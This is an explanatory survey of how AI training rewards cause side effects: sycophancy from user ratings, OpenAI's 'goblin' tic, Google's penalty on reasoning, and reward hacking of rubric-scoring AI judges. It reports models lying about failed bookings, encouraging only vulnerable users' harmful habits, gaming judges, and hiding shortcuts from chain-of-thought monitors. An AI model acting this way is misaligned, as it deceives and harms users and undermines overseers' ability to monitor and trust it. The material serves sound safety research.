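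In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made most users in the second setting sensible, leaving only 2% who were vulnerable and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and the model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before this training.

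Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the safety scores but reduced the bad behaviour only slightly. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version with a constitution-like prompt. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The AI judge often missed this subtler tactic.

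Williams and colleagues told the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't measure how often real people do. But it shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users who do.

### What OpenAI changed, and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

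OpenAI added another judged reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader in these tests was independent of the one used in training. If it was the same, the results partly measure how well the models learned to satisfy that grader.

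Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. But some users found the new model cold, and OpenAI was still under pressure to reward approval. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

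Sycophancy remains common in open-weight models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Purely pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of these versions had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet had any preference training, so rewards for approval can't be the whole explanation.

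These figures also depend on what each researcher counts as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it and noted that existing research doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Changing an answer after a user objects can be sycophantic, or reasonable if the user is likely to know better.

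## Side effects of narrow reward signals: ChatGPT's goblins and Gemini's unmentioned shortcuts

The reward for user approval that OpenAI added to GPT-4o applied across different kinds of conversation, so it is not surprising that flattery appeared in all of them. Developers also use narrower signals, such as a reward for one optional personality or a penalty for one kind of cheating. In 2026 OpenAI and Google each described a narrow signal that changed behaviour it was not meant to affect.

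### A reward for a nerdy personality

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and until March 2026 one option was "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained the model for this role with a separate reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the reward also taught the model to put goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI doesn't say what computed the reward. No simple formula measures playfulness, so an AI judge or a reward model probably did, which would make this a judged reward.

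The first clear sign of ChatGPT's goblin habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

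The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. An internet trend would have spread more evenly. The system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit from one model to the next.

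To check, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing across tasks could have misled them, because a fantasy story may be more likely than an answer about tax both to mention goblins and to score highly for playfulness. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

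The difference within a task is also the one that drives training. Suppose a share p of the answers to a prompt mention goblins, and those answers score Δ higher on average than the rest. Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, p grows as 1/β increases, at the rate

p · (1 − p) · Δ

A small reward advantage is enough to make a habit much more common if it is consistent. If 1% of answers initially mention goblins, each of them scores 0.1 higher than every other answer, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the share rises to 6.9%. The KL divergence from the original model is then only 0.08, so the model has changed little by that measure.

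OpenAI's 76.2% figure gives the direction of Δ but not its size, and the company doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the increase the Nerdy reward caused.

The evaluator may not have made a mistake on any single answer. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition, which an evaluator that scores one answer at a time can't detect. The same was true of the stock phrases in Anthropic's early constitutional models.

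### How the habit reached other conversations

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but ChatGPT also mentioned goblins to users of other personalities. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

Mentions can grow by the same proportion and still differ greatly in number. If they rise from 1% to 7% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.07% without it, both have grown sevenfold. Training could produce this pattern by raising the model's score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context. A language model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities, so an equal increase in the score multiplies the odds of the word by the same factor whatever the prompt. OpenAI did not test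 this explanation, but it is plausible because one network writes all the personalities, and an update for one of them changes parameters that the others use.

Rewarded behaviour doesn't always spread like this. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users gave harmful encouragement only to the few vulnerable users. The other users rated such encouragement poorly, so training rewarded the model for treating the two groups differently. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any reward penalised mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

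A second route ran through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often while it trains.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The model that imitates them becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

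A model trained to imitate an example copies everything in it, including features that nobody chose the example for. If the Nerdy prompt has been removed from the example, the model also learns to use the tic in ordinary answers. A KL penalty in the next round of reinforcement learning gives little protection, because it measures the distance from a starting model that already has the tic.

Harmful traits can also spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, followed up Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

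### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be verbal tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

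These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is the best evidence in the account that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

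As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the network. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

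### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Developers use a reasoning model's chain of thought to catch cheating. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a model that read another model's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This works only if the cheating shows up in the reasoning, and a reward can train the model to leave it out.

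*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

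During the training run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to vocabulary, not to the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. The silent ones would rise from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. On this rough calculation, silent shortcuts quadrupled, but most shortcuts were still visible to someone who read the reasoning.

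Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer had no access to the reasoning. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. The passage compares the runs only on what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the penalty contributed to the 26% increase in signs of hacking. Models may learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning even without the penalty, because shortcuts earn reward.

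An invented example shows how a penalty can have this effect. An honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 on average, because it sometimes fails. A shortcut always earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it. The exact solution gives these shares of answers for different strengths of optimisation (a lower β is stronger).

| | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
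|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Before training | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| β = 0.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| β = 0.25 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| β = 0.1 | 29% | 4% | 67% |

The penalty seems to work under light optimisation, since honest attempts become slightly more common. But the silent shortcut, though rare at first, always earns the highest reward, so it takes over under heavy optimisation. OpenAI's experiments in *CoT Monitoring* showed a similar pattern. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light optimisation, but under heavier optimisation the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

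In the passage Cheng quotes, Google doesn't say what assigned the penalty. It may have been an AI judge or a program that searched for certain words, so the run is weak evidence about judged rewards in particular. The same problem can arise with any scorer that reads a model's account of its own conduct, because the model can raise its score by changing the account. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

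Google's side effect was also harder to notice than OpenAI's. The Nerdy reward changed how OpenAI's model wrote, and searching for one word was enough to reveal the change. A similar search in Google's run would have shown a 61% improvement instead of the side effect.

### AI judges that read the reasoning

OpenAI had a similar accident, and in this case AI judges certainly did the scoring. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the language models that graded some of the training of recent OpenAI models could see those models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic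 made the same mistake in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

Letting the judge see the reasoning is evidently not enough to produce an effect as large as the one at Google. A judge that sees the reasoning but scores only the final answer puts little pressure on the reasoning, whereas a penalty for shortcuts directly discourages the model from mentioning them. Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't remove all the pressure. In some experiments, models trained only to produce safe-looking answers also began to write safe-looking reasoning. The training transferred from the answer to the reasoning before it, much as the goblins spread from one personality to the others.

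### What company post-mortems cannot show

OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is coherent, but OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the cause. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often goblins appear. OpenAI instead retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, so a later fall in goblins wouldn't show which of these steps had worked. Google's second run was closer to a control, but one pair of runs can't show how much such results vary by chance.

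Published cases are also a poor guide to how common side effects are. Employees and users noticed the goblins because the word is rare and funny. If a reward had made the model slightly more likely to hedge or recommend seeing a lawyer, few people would have reported it, and no single word would have revealed it. Companies also choose which investigations to publish.

Better measurement might help with the first problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. For the goblins, a developer could begin with the score difference Δ. When the total reward is a weighted sum, Δ is the sum of each reward's difference multiplied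 by its weight, so the developer can calculate the Nerdy reward's share for any one prompt. Measuring how far the habit then spreads to other prompts still requires a training run with that reward switched off.

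## Rubrics scored by AI judges in medicine and science

OpenAI learned what its Nerdy reward favoured only by searching the model's outputs for particular words, because a single score doesn't show the reasons for it. A rubric makes those reasons visible. It is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. By 2025, reinforcement learning on measured rewards had greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. Medical advice and scientific explanations seldom have a single right answer to match, so developers also hoped that rubrics would provide a usable reward for them. Developers now use rubrics for proofs and creative writing as well.

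A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. It can also fail because the rubric leaves out something important, in which case even a perfect judge can reward a bad answer. The two faults need different fixes, and in 2026 researchers measured them separately.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones, with reference answers. They gave each question and its answer to a language model, which wrote a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

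One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended first dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. Under the rubric, an answer earns 5 points for using the right formula and 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It earns 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, 3 for showing the steps, 3 for using the patient's data, and 2 for interpreting the severity of the acidosis. It loses 1 point if it recommends the full dose without mentioning the risk.

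Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes or no for each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall and doesn't require developers to set weights by hand, but explicit aggregation shows exactly which criteria earned the reward.

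Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the explicit formula in a form that allows negative weights:

reward = (P + N) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met and 0 if not. P is the sum of wₖ · gₖ over the criteria with positive weights. N is the sum of |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) over the criteria with negative weights, so an answer earns these points by avoiding the faults those criteria describe.

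Suppose a rubric has a weight of 5 for the right dose, 3 for explaining the risk of overcorrection, and −2 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that gives the right dose and recommends no unsafe drug, but doesn't explain the risk, gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the explanation, the reward becomes (5 + 3 + 2)/10, or 1.0. If the other seven answers in the group score 0.7, GRPO gives this one an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, as if the answer had contained the explanation.

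Splitting a judgment into criteria should make the reward less noisy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, each with variance τ², the error in the reward has variance

τ² · Σ wₖ² / (Σ wₖ)²

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, this is 0.38 · τ², about as good as averaging 2.6 equally weighted criteria. Errors that the judge makes on every criterion, such as accepting vague statements, don't cancel out.

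### Gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote its rubrics, about 48,000 criteria in total, and an AI judge applies them. Gunjal and colleagues tested the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

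Policies trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than policies trained on a judge's overall rating of each answer from 1 to 10. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
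|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by a judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubrics beat a plain overall rating by 12 points, and showing the judge a reference answer accounted for about 8 of those points. Rubrics written without reference answers did hardly better than an overall rating with one. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from knowledge in the reference answer that the judge may lack, and less from the checklist itself. In this experiment, imitating expert answers did worse than training on any of the rewards.

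GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also have scored well. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its answer key played no part in training. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is much smaller than the gain on HealthBench, but it is better evidence of real improvement.

Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also tested whether such training carries over to other tasks. They generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They gave the passage behind each question to the judge but not to the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks not drawn from those documents. The researchers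 expected training to teach habits such as precision and step-by-step justification more than facts.

### One training judge against a panel of three

Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, measured how far a policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their design resembles the one Gao and colleagues used in 2022, but replaces the large reward model with three leading language models. One judge supplied the rewards during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the two scores comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

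The policy was again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, the researchers used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in separate runs with otherwise identical training settings.

Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejected:

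exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel members / weight of all new credits

Counting only new credits separates what the policy has just learned from what it could already do. The estimate is cautious because a credit counts as false only if all three members reject it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
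| The same, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in the number of false credits. If 39 of 100 new credits are false early in training and 39 of 60 are false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because the policy is making fewer real improvements. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the panel's scores. Even with the weak judge, the policy in medicine improved during the first half of training, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. The panel's score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

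Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They report that it lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

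The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to agreement on passes and on fails. The panel members and the strong training judge scored about 80, and the weak training judge scored about 75. The two training judges were therefore only about five points apart on ordinary answers, but they differed greatly in how much the policies trained against them exploited them. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures could vary.

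### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs, had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each, and sorted them into three types. The examples here are invented and use the bicarbonate question.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer states the formula but never applies it. |
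| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a partial dose without saying why, and the judge credits an explanation. |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The answer recommends "a cautious first dose", and the judge accepts this as 150 milliequivalents. |

The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. The judges did this even though their instructions were to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it. Grading each criterion separately changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

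The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes, and that mix barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore prevents most false credits but doesn't eliminate any type of mistake. It also costs considerably more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

A panel of leading models costs even more, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric in the prompt. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what rubrics reward. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score showed no problem. A developer could stop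 training at that point to avoid the later decline, but the policy would keep any bad habits it had already learned.

### Biases planted in the judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which weakness a policy will learn to exploit first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with one feature at a time on health conversations and instruction following.

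The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the health conversations, it learned to use blessings at about step 68 and the chosen words at step 91, but self-praise only at step 460. Early in training, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, but self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Training for quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first, which delayed its discovery. The policy never learned to use blessings in the instruction task or the special layout in the health task, probably because they were too rare for it to find.

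Ordinary training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, below that of the untrained model. Because the researchers added the bias deliberately, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two judges. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, but the features became common in the same order with a bonus of 0.3.

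Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late training logs to find when hacking began, though it doesn't correct the hacking. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs, whereas simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of them.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether a better judge is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. Misapplied criteria can't easily explain this reversal, because the same panel made both comparisons.

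Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The panel's prompt probably strengthened its preference for the untrained model, since the prompt was in some ways another rubric, with instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. No doctors or patients took part, so nobody knows how often people would prefer the untrained model. The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench's own prompts, where the panel chose the untrained model in about 57% of the pairs with a majority winner.

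The decline probably happened because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to see a doctor takes only a sentence, and the share of safety disclaimer criteria met rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

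Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The policy apparently made more false claims because it made more claims of every kind. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

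A rubric author who can list the facts a good answer should contain still can't list every way an answer might mislead. Gunjal and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model that wrote the pitfalls didn't anticipate the mistakes a policy would make. HealthBench also favors inclusion, though less strongly than their rubrics, with 76.1% of its weight on what an answer includes. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that answers haven't become bloated.

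Some criteria are themselves poor. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a simple question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. The rubric asks for a brief answer, but also for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section headed "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that meets all of these criteria writes much more than a parent needs. The rubric comes from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubrics for their experiments from the same collection.

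### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* also offers a remedy, which is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, keeping at least three. Yang and colleagues scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison within the group fair. When a rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may always get credit for being well organised, whatever the rest of the answer contains. With dropout, the policy earns no reward for the trick on steps that omit its criterion, but an answer that is good in many respects still scores well.

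They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, for the reference score. None of the test prompts appeared in training, though the science prompts came from a dataset that also supplied training prompts. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter policy, and "late in training" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 50% dropped |
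|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Reference score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria wrongly credited late in training | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The training judge still credited many criteria that the reference judge rejected.

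The gain in medicine from dropping half the rubric's criteria may not be real. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter medical policy this way twice, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 with the full rubric. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%. Doing so added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0, perhaps because it increased the reward for criteria the policy was learning to game.

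Dropout uses the criteria as written, so it can't penalise a fault that none of them mentions. The reference judge in these experiments also scored answers with rubrics. Answers could therefore have become worse in ways the rubrics don't cover without lowering the reference score.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Another team repaired the rubric itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, let language models look for gaps before training begins, in four steps:

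1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. The usual judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, another judge checks that the fault is present and really makes the answer worse.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the fault.
4. The judge scores the answer again. The revision stands only if the score has fallen and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria have survived.

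The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check for the false location.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer that contained them, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria.

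Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on about 2,000 chat prompts. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style, which suggests that they were not simply padding their answers. But the evidence on reward hacking is indirect and comes from general chat graded by GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show that the method would prevent the decline seen in medicine.

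The training judge can still misapply a repaired rubric, although more precise criteria may make this less likely. The method also depends on AI judges to confirm each fault. If they mistake a good feature for a fault, the repaired rubric will penalise it.

### Guards for retrieval systems, and juries

When a system is meant to base its answers on documents it looks up, an AI judge may reward a fluent, made-up answer that has nothing to do with those documents. Researchers have deliberately tuned a retrieval system to score well with an AI judge, and it reached near-perfect scores when they knew or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the facts it would check.

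*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. It also limits the score when a policy retrieves too much. A simple program, rather than the judge, caps the score at 0.2 if the answer has no words in common with the retrieved text. This catches an answer that ignores the text entirely, but an answer that copies a few words from it and invents the rest would still pass. Varying the prompt doesn't help with mistakes that the judge makes whatever the wording.

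Adding more judges has a similar limit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines what a policy inherits from the judge that trains it. If a judge has slight doubts about some kinds of answer, the policy can learn to consistently refuse to give them. Using several judges doesn't remove the doubts they share, so the policy can still learn to refuse.

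## Mathematical proofs graded by a trained verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

A careless judge does more harm when grading mathematical proofs than medical answers, because one false step can make the rest of a proof worthless, while a medical answer can contain several errors and still earn most of the points on its rubric. In November 2025 DeepSeek published a model that had learned to write proofs from an AI judge's scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the judge, called a verifier, and kept it from inventing faults.

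### Why an answer key cannot grade a proof

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid method. A grader that checked only the final answer would give this full marks, and reinforcement learning on those marks would make the trick more frequent. Language models make subtler mistakes of the same kind. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including assuming the conclusion, testing a few small cases instead of proving the general one, and making up theorems.

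Many proof problems also have no final answer to check against a reference. If the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the question already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with it. One attempt might only check that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. Another might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and add them to get 2(a + b + 1). Only the second is a proof, and a grader has to follow the argument to tell.

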